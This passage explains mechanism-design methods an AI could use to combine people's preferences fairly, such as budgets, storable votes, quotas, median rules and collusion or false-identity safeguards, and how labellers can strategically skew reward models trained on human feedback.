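Once there is a second decision, such as whether to replace the sofa, the way the housemates split their credits starts to show which decision each cares about more. Suppose the third housemate cares five times as much about the dog as about the sofa, and the other two care five times as much about the sofa. With 26 credits, each can buy five votes on the decision they care about more and one on the other. The dog loses five votes to two. If the first two want a new sofa and the third doesn't, the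 new sofa wins ten votes to one.

A person with $100 at stake on the dog and $20 on the sofa would split the credits the same way as someone with $1 at stake on the dog and 20 cents on the sofa. The credits show which decisions matter most to a party, but not whether that party cares more than others do, so a party that cares intensely about everything has no more influence than one that hardly cares about anything.

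Organizations have long used a simpler kind of budget called *cumulative voting*, in which each voter spreads a fixed number of votes over the candidates in one election. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, note that it was the norm in elections to the Illinois lower house until 1980. Many corporate boards use it, and some local governments have adopted it to remedy violations of fair representation. It helps minorities because they can put all their votes on one candidate.

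A budget doesn't make honesty the best reply in every case. If the third housemate learns that a visiting landlord will cast ten votes against the dog, it makes sense to spend everything on the sofa. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, cite a proof by Rafael Hortala-Vallve that rules out a complete fix. For a finite number of similar yes-or-no decisions without payments, no nontrivial rule makes honesty optimal whatever the other parties' preferences turn out to be. ("Nontrivial" must mean here that the rule responds to intensity, since a separate majority vote on each decision is strategyproof.)

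### Paying with the chance of a favourite

Even in a single decision without money, a party can give up something of value, namely part of its chance of getting its favourite option. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, use this to decide when two people should compromise. One likes Italian food best, English second and Chinese least, and the other has the opposite ranking. Each values their favourite at 1, their least favourite at 0 and the English restaurant at a number in between that only they know. The English restaurant is the best choice overall if those two numbers, t₁ and t₂, add up to more than 1.

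If the AI just asks the partners how much they like the compromise, each has a reason to understate it in the hope of getting their favourite restaurant. In Börgers and Postl's solution, a high report raises the chance of the compromise and lowers the chance of that partner's favourite. The chance of the favourite has to fall because people would overstate how much they like the compromise if a high report only reduced the chance of their least favourite restaurant.

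Ideally, the AI would choose the compromise if t₁ + t₂ is above 1, and otherwise give the first partner their favourite with probability 1 − t₂ and the second partner theirs with probability 1 − t₁. The first partner would then want the compromise exactly when t₁ is above 1 − t₂, which is when the AI would choose it. But with values of 0.3 and 0.4, the partners would need chances of 60 and 70 percent, which add up to 130 percent. Börgers and Postl prove that every rule that always makes the best choice and rewards honesty needs probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent on average.

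Using a feasible rule instead of the ideal one loses little value. Börgers and Postl calculated the best feasible rule for the case where each private value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It differs from the ideal mainly in ruling out the compromise when either partner values it at less than about 0.08, and it loses about 0.015 percent of the total value. Always choosing the compromise would lose about 14 percent. They tried 100 different distributions of private values, and the loss was below 0.025 percent in every one.

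At least in this setting, an AI that always splits the difference therefore loses some benefit to the partners that it could recover without payments. To recover it, the AI has to know the distribution of private values and be sure that the partners' rankings are opposed. The rule it would use is also hard to explain, because when it doesn't choose the compromise, the chances it gives the two favourites seem to follow no particular pattern. People may not accept a lottery whose odds nobody can justify to them.

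### Limiting how often a party can claim to care

If similar decisions come up repeatedly, the AI can limit how many of them a party may call important. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) prove in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that such limits make the loss from strategic behaviour negligible when the number of decisions is large.

In a longer version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) work through a case with two parties and yes-or-no decisions. On each decision, each party's value for a yes is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Ideally, the party that cares more would win each disagreement, with a coin toss if they care equally. With only one decision, both always claim to care a lot, so the AI can do no better than toss a coin whenever they disagree.

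Now suppose there are two decisions and each party must call exactly one of them important. One party values them at 2 and 1, and the other at −1 and −2. If the AI tossed a coin for each decision, each party might win the one it cares about less, and both would want to swap. With the limit, both can truthfully name the decision they care about more, and each wins it.

The limit sometimes forces a party to misreport, because a party that cares equally about both decisions has to choose one at random. Even so, when two parties disagree and one cares more, the AI picks the wrong side a quarter of the time with two linked decisions, compared with half the time for a coin flip.

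With more decisions, each party has to call half of them important, and chance is less likely to force a misreport. In this example, a party has to misstate its intensity on the following share of decisions, on average:

| Number of linked decisions | Forced misstatements |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% |

Jackson and Sonnenschein show that this share shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions.

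A party has little reason to misreport its priorities more than it has to. If it calls a minor decision important, it has to call an important one minor, and so loses influence where it cares more. This holds as long as the party expects the others to report in much the same way on every decision. If it knows that nobody will oppose it on one important decision, it can call that decision minor and call another one important instead.

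The general theorem covers any finite set of options and preferences. Each party must report each kind of preference as often as the AI would expect it to occur, and the AI then applies its chosen rule as if the reports were true. The theorem requires a rule that the parties couldn't all improve on before they learned their preferences. With enough decisions, every equilibrium gives the parties about what they would get if everyone were honest. A party that reports as truthfully as the limits on reports allow gets about that much whatever the others do. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found that a bound in the paper's definition of truthfulness was too tight, but the theorem holds with a looser one.

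Linking also helps in a kind of dispute that payments alone can't solve. Suppose an AI sets a price halfway between the values a seller and a buyer report for an item. The seller's true value is 0 or 8 and the buyer's is 10 or 2, each with equal probability. A seller whose value is 0 earns an average of 3 by being honest, because the price is 5 or 1. If the seller claims 8, the sale goes through only half the time, but at a price of 9, so the average rises to 4.5.

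For a single sale at a halfway price, the AI could remove this incentive to exaggerate only by blocking three in eight of the sales where one side is eager and the other reluctant. If the two sides trade many items, it can instead require each to claim reluctance on exactly half of them, and nearly all the worthwhile sales then go ahead. Jackson and Sonnenschein also let each party refuse the whole package, in case its true values happen to be unusual.

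The theorem assumes that preferences are independent across parties and decisions, and that the designer knows how often each kind of preference occurs. Ball and Kattwinkel examine what happens when a limit doesn't match a party's real situation, as when a teacher bound by a grading curve has a class where most students deserve an A. A department has the same problem if it has an unusually bad year after using up its claims of urgency.

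A mismatch can also lead to more lies than it requires. Suppose a party has to call one decision minor, one moderate and one important, but it actually considers one moderate and two important. It could comply with one lie, by calling an important decision minor. But it might prefer to tell two, by calling that decision moderate and the moderate one minor. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies". They prove a limit on the resulting errors and show that no other method without payments can improve on it.

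Ball and Kattwinkel give an example of a doctor with 200 patients who must prescribe each of three medications to a fixed number of them. On average, at most 10 percent get the wrong medication. With many patients, if the quota underestimates the need for one medication by 1 percentage point, fewer than 2 percent get the wrong one. So small errors in a quota do limited harm. Ball and Kattwinkel also find that quotas don't depend much on what parties believe about each other, since everyone knows that the others face quotas too.

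### Storable votes

Alessandra Casella's *storable votes* are simpler because the AI doesn't need to know how often parties have strong preferences. Each party gets a stock of votes to spend over a series of yes-or-no decisions, and each decision goes to the side that spends more votes on it. A party that expects to care more about a later decision can save votes for it.

Casella and colleagues tested this with about 180 students at two Californian universities. In groups of two, three or six, the students voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer randomly drew how much each student would gain or lose, and students saw the amount for each proposal only when it came up for a vote.

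The table shows how well each method should do in theory. A score of 100 means the side with more at stake always wins, and 0 means the decision is random unless everyone agrees.

| Group size | Proposals | Storable votes | One vote per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 37 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 80.4 to 85.7, depending on the equilibrium | 85.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
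| 6 | 3 | 86.1 | 80.8 |

Storable votes help groups of two and six partly because ordinary votes in those groups can tie. Groups of three never tie, and storable votes do no better there than ordinary votes and may do worse. One reason is that once members have different numbers of votes left, a member who casts more votes than another may not care more. Majority voting is probably the better choice for a committee of three.

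The students' results matched these predictions almost exactly, although most students didn't use the equilibrium thresholds for deciding when to spend a vote, which are complicated to work out. Nearly all of them cast more votes when they had more at stake, and that seems to have been enough to produce the predicted results. This is encouraging for an AI whose users won't study the rules. However, the stakes in the experiment were random and independent, and a party whose strong preferences all arise in the same month might do much worse.

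Storable votes can also help a permanent minority win occasionally by letting it save its votes. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, find that the system could increase the power of minorities without sacrificing efficiency overall.

Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest a stricter version, in which each party has votes of different strengths and must use exactly one on each decision. Parties then can't put several votes on one issue, which makes the best strategy easier to find. In either version, near the end of a series, one party may have strong votes left for trivial decisions while another has none for an emergency.

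### Taking turns

If parties take turns deciding, they don't have to report how much they care. For example, an AI can let two colleagues who share an office choose the temperature on alternate days. Neither gets an extra day by claiming to care more. As long as a choice doesn't affect later days, neither gains by asking for a temperature other than the one they prefer, for the same reason as under random dictatorship.

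A schedule of turns loses nothing if the stakes never vary, and it loses more the more they vary. Suppose two parties always disagree, and on each decision each is equally likely to have 1 or 5 at stake. If the party with more at stake always won, the winner's stake would average 4. With turns it averages 3, the same as with a coin toss, because a party's turn is as likely to fall on a minor decision as on an important one. If the AI paired decisions and let each party mark one in each pair as important, the average would be 3.5.

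When the AI knows all the decisions in advance, parties can take turns picking which decision to control. Each will tend to pick the ones it cares about most, so the division of control partly reflects how strongly each party cares. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite a 1992 result by Preston McAfee that dividing objects this way comes close to full efficiency as the number of objects grows, under some symmetry assumptions. Parties still have some room for strategy, because one that knows nobody else wants its favourite can first take something another party was about to choose and pick its favourite later.

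### Systems that serve a whole population

Methods based on money are usually the wrong choice for an AI that serves a city or a whole customer base. Few people would accept a public service that sides with whoever would pay more, and there is no way to equalise the payments when the same sum means far more to some people than to others.

Equal budgets of points or storable votes work better when people make many similar decisions together, such as monthly choices about a neighbourhood's budget. The credits shouldn't be for sale, because richer people could then buy more influence. The AI also has to make sure that each person has only one account. Under quadratic pricing, casting five votes from one account uses 25 credits, but casting one vote from each of five accounts uses only 5 in total.

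A group can also gain an advantage by influencing which decisions are included. Suppose people may call half of the decisions important, and one group cares about all ten on the agenda. If it gets ten more added that it doesn't care about, it can call all of the original ten important. Someone other than the parties should therefore set the agenda, and the AI should be suspicious of a sudden increase in minor proposals.

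To set quotas on strong claims, the designer needs reliable data about how often people have strong preferences, and should update the quotas as that frequency changes. Even an accurate quota can be unfair to individuals, because it is based on what is typical. A wheelchair user may have a strong and legitimate interest in every decision about a building. A budget of points would force that person to give up access to one floor to get it on another. It is better to verify such needs with evidence and guarantee them in advance, so that people use their points only on what remains.

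If most people take part only once, a budget won't limit exaggeration, because they have no other decisions to save it for. The designer should not ask how much people care, and should instead use a majority vote for a yes-or-no choice or the median answer for a number. Taking turns suits small, stable groups within the population, such as people who share an office or a court, if each turn is worth about the same.

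## Groups that coordinate their reports

Two or more parties who agree on what to report may be able to exploit a rule that a single liar can't. Under the average rule, an agreement mostly combines lies that each member would have been willing to tell alone. Suppose 90 people want 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and ten want 40, so the honest average is 58. If all ten report 0, the average falls to 54. One of them acting alone would lower it by only 0.4 points and might not bother, so the agreement helps by getting all ten to act. The ninety can then raise the average to 60 by each reporting about 67. Under the median rule, the outcome is 60 whatever the ten report, as long as the ninety report honestly.

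### Why groups can't exploit a median

The median rule is *group-strategyproof* when preferences are single-peaked, meaning no group of parties can coordinate false reports so that all of them gain. Any group that moves the outcome by misreporting leaves at least one of its members worse off.

To see why, suppose there is an odd number of parties, the honest median is m, and a group's false reports raise it. More than half of the honest reports are at m or below. The median can rise only if the group moves at least one of those reports above m. The party that made that report has an ideal point at m or lower, so it prefers m to the higher outcome. The same argument works in reverse for a group that lowers the median. Phantoms don't affect the proof, because they are reports that nobody can change.

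In the running example, where the parties want 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, the parties at 5 and 15 can't lower the median of 25 without help from someone who wants 25 or more. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits Moulin with the general result that when preferences are single-peaked, every strategyproof rule is also group-strategyproof. A designer who chooses a phantom rule to stop individual liars therefore also gets protection against groups.

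That protection doesn't extend to bribes. Suppose each party would pay $1 to bring the outcome one point closer to its own position. Moving the outcome from 25 to 15 is worth a total of $20 to the parties at 5 and 15, and costs the party at 25 the equivalent of $10. If the first two together pay the third $12 to report 15, all three gain.

Parties can also trade favours when the AI takes a separate median on each issue. The buyer and supplier described earlier get 50 on both price and delivery if they are honest, though both would prefer a price of 20 and a delivery date of 0. They can get that outcome by both reporting it. Both gain here, but in a larger group the same kind of trade could harm the parties left out.

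*Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves a similar limit for parties that report a range instead of a single value. With two or more parties, no rule in its model is group-strategyproof and efficient while treating all parties alike. A likely reason is that a range has two ends, so members of a group can give way on one end in return for a gain on the other, as they could with two issues.

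Groups can also exploit the median if some preferences aren't single-peaked. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) consider groups whose members know each other's preferences but not how people outside the group will vote, in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*. They call a false joint report obvious if it rules out an outcome that every member likes less than any outcome still possible, or if it makes possible an outcome that every member prefers to any that could result from honest reports.

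Suppose five parties use the median of their reports to choose between no funding, half funding and full funding for a road. Three of them like half funding least. One of these three most wants no funding, and the other two most want full funding. If the three report honestly and the other two parties ask for half funding, half funding wins. If all three report full funding, it wins whatever the other two report. Arribillaga and colleagues' results imply that under the plain median, with an odd number of parties and at least three options, no group smaller than half the parties has an obvious manipulation, but some bare majority does.

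Under random dictatorship, groups gain by reporting more moderate positions. If the parties at 65 and 85 care about squared distance, both do better if they both report 75, because each then avoids the risk of getting the other's ideal point. All five parties would gain by agreeing to report 39. But a party that trusted the others to report 39 would do better still by reporting its own ideal point.

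### Payments and quadratic voting

Pivotal payments make honesty the best strategy for each party acting alone, but two parties can get around them by coordinating their reports. The three housemates' true values for getting a dog are +1, +1 and −5, so the AI should say no. If the two who want a dog each report +10, the total is +15 and the AI says yes. A party pays only if leaving out its report would change the decision. If either of these two reports is left out, the total is still +5, so neither housemate pays.

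Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, calls vulnerability to coordinated reports perhaps the most severe defect of pivotal payments. Any two people can get what they want for free by reporting large enough numbers, and so can one person posing as two. Capping the reports doesn't help much, because a slightly larger group can still succeed. A cap also makes the AI less sensitive to real differences in how strongly people feel.

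Neither housemate has a reason to break the agreement. A housemate who reports +1 after all saves nothing, and the other then has to pay 4 for a dog they value at 1.

*Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) argues that collusion is riskier when honesty is a party's only best reply. The payments that make the average rule strategyproof also make honesty the only best reply. Suppose the parties at 65 and 85 in the running example agree to add 10 points to their reports. The table shows each party's loss in cents, counting both its squared distance from the outcome and its payment.

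| Who adds 10 points | Loss of the party at 65 | Loss of the party at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 845 | 2,645 |
| Both | 740 | 2,440 |
| Only the party at 85 | 720 | 2,665 |
| Only the party at 65 | 865 | 2,420 |

Both parties gain if they keep the agreement, but each gains more by breaking it. A party that keeps it while the other breaks it does worse than if both had reported honestly. The budgeting paper concludes that such coalitions may be unlikely to form, because the members can't trust each other. That conclusion is based on incentives, though, and colleagues who have to work together next week may well keep their word.

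Groups can exploit quadratic voting in the same way as a person with duplicate accounts, because a given number of votes costs less in total when it is spread over more buyers. Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, point out that people with strong preferences therefore have a reason to pay their friends, and perhaps strangers, to vote on their behalf.

Weyl explains that a group of M people acting in its joint interest also buys M times as many votes in total as its members would buy separately, because each member counts the benefit to the others. In the earlier example, two housemates with $20 at stake each buy one vote, believing that every vote has a 10 percent chance of changing the result. Counting the effect of both votes, each expects to be $3 better off. If they agree to buy two votes each, both expect $4. But if one goes back to a single vote, that person expects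 $5 and the other $2.

Weyl, who proposed quadratic voting with Lalley, estimates how many people would have to collude to do serious damage in a vote the size of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. Three to seven people with extreme stakes might be enough if they trusted each other and nobody expected them to collude. It would take nearly 100 if members of the group could defect, and roughly 1,000 if other voters expected the collusion and bought more votes in response.

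Weyl derived these figures from approximations that he did not fully prove, and they depend on how widely people's stakes vary. If stakes have an upper limit, an unexpected group of two could be enough. The larger figures also depend on a large electorate, so a committee of seven can't rely on them.

Giving everyone a fixed budget of credits doesn't prevent collusion either. Suppose two people each have 32 credits and favour different projects. Acting alone, each can buy about 5.7 votes for their own project. If both split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets eight votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes this √2-fold gain and suggests changing the voters often, since people who won't meet again have less reason to return a favour.

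Even opponents can benefit from coordinating their votes. If one person casts three votes for a proposal and another casts two against it, they spend 9 and 4 credits. If the first instead casts one vote and the second casts none, the net vote is the same, and they save 8 and 4 credits for other decisions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) uses this kind of saving to define a stricter form of collusion, in which no member ends up worse off.

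Secrecy makes votes harder to buy, but a buyer can still use a list of payments without names to check whether voters complied. Park and Rivest describe a buyer who tells two sympathetic voters to spend exactly $42.13 each, then looks for that amount in the list. For $84.26, the buyer gets votes that would have cost one person $168.52. An AI that runs quadratic voting should therefore publish only totals.

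### False identities and inflated groups

A party that can't find allies may be able to fake them, because one person can send several reports if the AI accepts them from anyone with an email address. The table shows how many fake reports a party must add to move the outcome to its ideal point, assuming that it also chooses its own report to help reach that point and that everyone else is honest.

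| Party adding fake reports | Fakes needed under the average rule | Fakes needed under the median rule |
|---|---|---|
| The party at 65 in the running example | 3 | 2 |
| The party at 85 in the running example | 15 | 4 |
| One of the ten people at 40, with ninety at 60 | 44 | 81 |

The median rule is easier to capture than the average rule in the running example but harder in the larger group. In a group of n, n − 1 fakes are always enough for a party to capture the median, because its reports are then a majority. Each fake moves the average a little, but the median can stay the same through many fakes and then jump. In the larger group, the median is still 60 after 79 fakes at 40, but 81 bring it down to 40.

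Random dictatorship has the same weakness. A party that adds four fake parties to a group of five raises its chance of deciding the outcome from 20 to 56 percent.

A group that overstates its size has the same effect. Suppose an AI weights two associations by their membership. One has 60 members who want 30, and the other has 40 who want 70. The weighted average is 46 and the median is 30. If the second association claims 61 members, the average rises to about 50, but the median rises to 70.

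Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, worked out which rules never reward a party for using extra identities. They considered efficient rules that don't use chance and treat all reports alike. To resist false names, such a rule must put all its phantoms at one value and keep them there however many reports come in. The outcome is that value if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise the report closest to it.

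Under these rules, a party gains nothing from submitting extra reports, because one can do everything that many could. Suppose the fixed value is 50. If one party wants less than 50 and another wants more, the outcome is 50, and more reports can't change it. If everyone else wants more than 50, the outcome is the lowest report. A party can lower that outcome with a single report but can't raise it by adding fake ones.

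The drawback is that the rule ignores how many people are on each side. With ninety people at 60 and ten at 40, the outcome is 50, and the total distance from the ideal points is 1,000, compared with 200 under the median rule. The outcome would still be 50 if only one person were at 40 and the other ninety-nine were at 60.

Todo and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable. For any rule that resists false names, the worst-case ratio between the total distance and the smallest possible total grows in proportion to the number of parties, n. Choosing at random helps only slightly. The AI could choose the lowest report with probability ¼, the highest with probability ¼, and the point halfway between them with probability ½. This rule resists false names, but its worst-case ratio is n/2, compared with n − 1 for always choosing the lowest report.

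A designer who cares only about the worst-off party gives up less. Among strategyproof rules that don't use chance, none has a better worst case for that party than always choosing the lowest report.

A less drastic approach protects only the status quo and assumes that fakes make up a limited share of the reports. *Safe Voting* (2020) describes one such rule. If the median is above the status quo, the AI drops a fixed share of the highest reports and takes the median again. It makes the change only if the new median is still above the status quo. If the original median is below the status quo, the AI drops the lowest reports instead.

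Suppose the status quo is 50, 45 people want to keep it, 35 want 60, and someone adds 20 fake reports asking for 100. The median is then 60. If the AI drops the top 20 percent of reports, 45 of the remaining 80 are at 50, so the median stays at the status quo. According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), rules built on this idea can let genuine voters change the status quo even when up to a third of the voters are fake. But a designer has to estimate the share of fakes, and a high estimate makes it harder for genuine voters to change the status quo.

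That share can be very large where identities are easy to create. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews of AI agents on three blockchains and flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as false identities. The researchers inferred this from shared sources of funding, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. Without the flagged reviews, many agents had no rating. No rule for combining reports could have made those ratings reliable, so an AI in a similar setting has to check identities before it counts any reports.

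### What holds a group together

A group first has to agree on what it wants. Under the average rule, the parties at 65 and 85 both want a higher outcome until it reaches 65, after which they disagree. Parties with the same ideal point already agree, and they can coordinate their reports to avoid overshooting. The four parties at 40 overshot and got 20 because they didn't know what the others wanted. If they had agreed to report 25 each, the outcome would have been 40, which even the party at 100 would have preferred.

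The members also have to keep to the agreement. This is easy under the average rule, because exaggerating also helps each member personally until the outcome reaches their ideal point. Defection is a much greater threat to a group whose members have to spend money.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) gives an example from *quadratic funding*, which uses a central fund to top up private donations and gives more to projects with many donors. A hundred people each donate $1,000 to a sham project, receive $1 million and share it equally, so each profits by $9,000. A member who secretly donates nothing still gets $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from donating. The group therefore needs a way to check who has paid.

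*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) finds that in groups of more than two, colluding can still be profitable when some members defect. Buterin and colleagues also point out a tension in trying to prevent collusion, since the strong community ties that quadratic funding is meant to encourage also make cheating easier.

Groups can coordinate without cheating. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) argues that collusion seems impossible to avoid in voting and compares it to forming a political party. An AI that serves a workplace can hardly forbid its users to discuss the temperature, but it has better grounds to forbid bribes and false accounts.

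Publishing the rule helps a group coordinate, because its members can calculate what to report. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that people who rate an AI model's answers become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their ratings. Hiding the rule offers little protection if the group could discover from a few trials that it is an average. Hiding it also prevents honest parties from checking the result.

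An AI adviser could make coordination even easier. If many members of a group ask the same adviser how to report, it could give them matching advice even if they never talk to each other. It could also find trades across issues that people would miss, and reassure each member that the others had received the same instructions. This prediction about behaviour follows from how the rules work, but people may ignore the advice or object to it.

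The best evidence on small coordinated groups comes from Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree agree that it is helpful, which should make it hard for one faction to control. Using data from the system, *Gaming Consensus* (2026) calculates that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for publication. In a simulation, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds that about 20 percent of raters can block helpful notes with a particular slant if they coordinate. Neither study measures how often groups actually try to do this.

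## AI models trained on the pooled feedback of many people

Community Notes combines people's ratings to decide whether to publish a note, whereas the developer of a language model combines ratings to change how the model answers everyone, including on subjects nobody rated. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People called labellers see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they chose. If the labellers want different things, some may get a model closer to what they want by choosing an answer they don't prefer.

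### From comparisons to a Borda count

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure. The developer first fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted probability that a labeller chooses A is

1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being chosen by a labeller. A 1-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 percent. The developer picks the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible. It then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers without drifting too far from how it answered before.

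When labellers disagree, this procedure averages their choices. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Raising an answer's score improves the fit as long as the answer wins more comparisons than the scores predict, and lowering it helps if the answer wins fewer. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, which is an average over labellers that counts each win as 1 and each loss as 0.

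An answer that wins more often gets a higher score, so the scores rank the answers as a Borda count would. The Borda count is the points system under which Ana got her first choice of city by lying about Berlin. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training on human feedback implicitly uses a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

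Suppose 100 labellers compare three answers. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each answer wins.

| Answer | All labellers honest | 21 of the 60 report A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 59.5% |
| C | 20% | 30.5% |

If everyone is honest, B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. The fitted scores predict that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, although 60 of the 100 labellers chose A over B. But if 21 of those 60 pretend to like B less than C, their favourite, A, gets the highest score. Labellers can't report the strength of their preferences in a comparison, but these 21 exaggerated the gap between A and B by ranking C between them.

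Training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. B's honest score is about 0.3 points higher than A's. In the standard method, an answer's final probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(β × score), where β is a number the developer chooses. If β is 10 and the model was originally equally likely to give A or B, it becomes about 20 times as likely to give B as A.

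The result also depends on which answers are compared. If nobody had shown the labellers C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer and that adding these copies to the comparisons can change the scores of other answers. Someone who can influence which answers the labellers see may therefore be able to change the result without misreporting anything.

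Real training matches the Borda count only approximately, because labellers compare a tiny fraction of possible answers and the reward model estimates the rest. Some developers also replace each set of conflicting choices with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, A would beat both other answers, so the 60 would have no reason to lie and the 40 would lose the compromise.

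The Borda count also gives little weight to strong feelings. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a minority of low-income students care a lot about hearing about Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, but the trained scores don't reflect how much they care. Developers who want to protect such a minority have proposed methods that estimate how strongly each person feels, but labellers can then exaggerate the strength of their feelings too.

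### Averaging people's moral priorities

In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed averaging people's moral priorities to guide self-driving cars. They used data from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose between two outcomes of an accident. Their method turns each person's choices into a *preference vector*, a list of weights on the features of an outcome, and averages the vectors. A car would multiply each outcome's features by the average weights, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest total.

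Doubling every weight in the average vector changes no decision, so only the vector's direction matters, unlike in an average of temperatures. Feffer and colleagues analyse this average for a majority and a minority, each made up of people who agree with one another. They assume that all vectors have the same length and that features occur equally often in all directions. Under these assumptions, the share of pairs of outcomes on which two vectors disagree is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees.

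The minority wins a share of the disputed pairs equal to the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. This gives the following results when everyone is honest.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
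| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The minority's influence falls furthest below its share when the groups disagree most. Vectors that point in nearly opposite directions mostly cancel out, leaving a result that points mainly in the majority's direction.

Strategic reporting makes this worse. Feffer and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium where each group settles on a definite report, the majority wins every dispute. If the minority is 30 percent of the population, its best report is at right angles to the majority's true vector, which pulls the average sideways by 0.3. The majority responds by tilting its own report about 25.4° the other way, which produces an opposing pull of 0.7 × sin 25.4°, or 0.3. The two pulls cancel, so the average points exactly along the majority's true vector.

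The minority can't improve on this, because whatever the majority reports, the minority can turn the average by at most about 25 degrees, which only brings it back to the majority's true position. On a scale from 0 to 100, the parties at 65 and 85 kept some influence because the other three couldn't report less than 0. Directions have no such limit, so the majority can always shift its report far enough to counter the minority.

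Some pairs of groups never reach an equilibrium of this kind. This happens when the angle between the groups is about 155 degrees or more with a 30 percent minority, or about 138 degrees or more with a 40 percent minority. The system is therefore least stable when the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, which is also when people would most want a dependable compromise.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't have to coordinate to produce these results. But each person would need to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups, and be able to report a vector directly. Participants in the Moral Machine only chose between pictures, so they would have found it much harder to choose false answers that would move the average where they wanted.

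Taking the median of each weight separately would remove the reason to lie, but unlike random dictatorship, it wouldn't protect the minority. In this model, the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest.

### How much damage one labeller can do

A single labeller usually can't control an average, though a large enough group can. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one labeller can still ruin the result under a method that estimates how strongly each person feels and maximises the total. They assume that each labeller values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights.

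Their simplest example has two labellers who each care about only one feature of an answer, say detail for the first and humour for the second. Answer A scores ½ on both features, and answer B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on humour. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's ¾. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, A's total falls to ½ and B wins. The first labeller then gets ¾ on detail instead of ½.

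Protecting the worst-off labeller doesn't solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues also examine a method that scores each answer by its lowest value to any labeller, then chooses the answer with the highest score. If the second labeller gives each feature a weight of ½, that method picks A, which is worth ½ to both. The same lie makes A look worthless to the first labeller, so the method switches to B.

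The more damaging example uses a feature that nobody cares about, such as semicolons. Suppose ten labellers each give a weight of 1 to accuracy, and an eleventh gives a weight of 1 to humour. Answer A is worth almost exactly 1 to each of the ten. Answer B has no accuracy, a humour value of 0.01, and almost the maximum amount of semicolons. If everyone is honest, A wins by about 10 to 0.01. If the eleventh labeller claims to give semicolons a weight of 10, B's total rises slightly above A's. B then wins, so the ten get nothing and the eleventh gains 0.01.

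This example depends on letting one person claim a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. Labellers who compare answers can claim a larger weight by choosing more consistently. Under the standard formula, if two answers differ by 1 on a feature, someone with a weight of 1 on that feature chooses the better answer 73 percent of the time, while someone with a weight of 10 does so more than 99.99 percent of the time. A developer could block the attack by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but the first labeller's lie in the two-person example would still work.

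Consistency may not be a good measure of strength. Many people with a mild preference would choose the answer they like better every time, without meaning to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers labellers who always choose what they report preferring, so they can misstate the direction of a preference but not its strength. In that paper's model, training then approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue separately. But not every use of comparisons can be strategyproof, because the 21 labellers who misreported B and C gained by misstating only the order.

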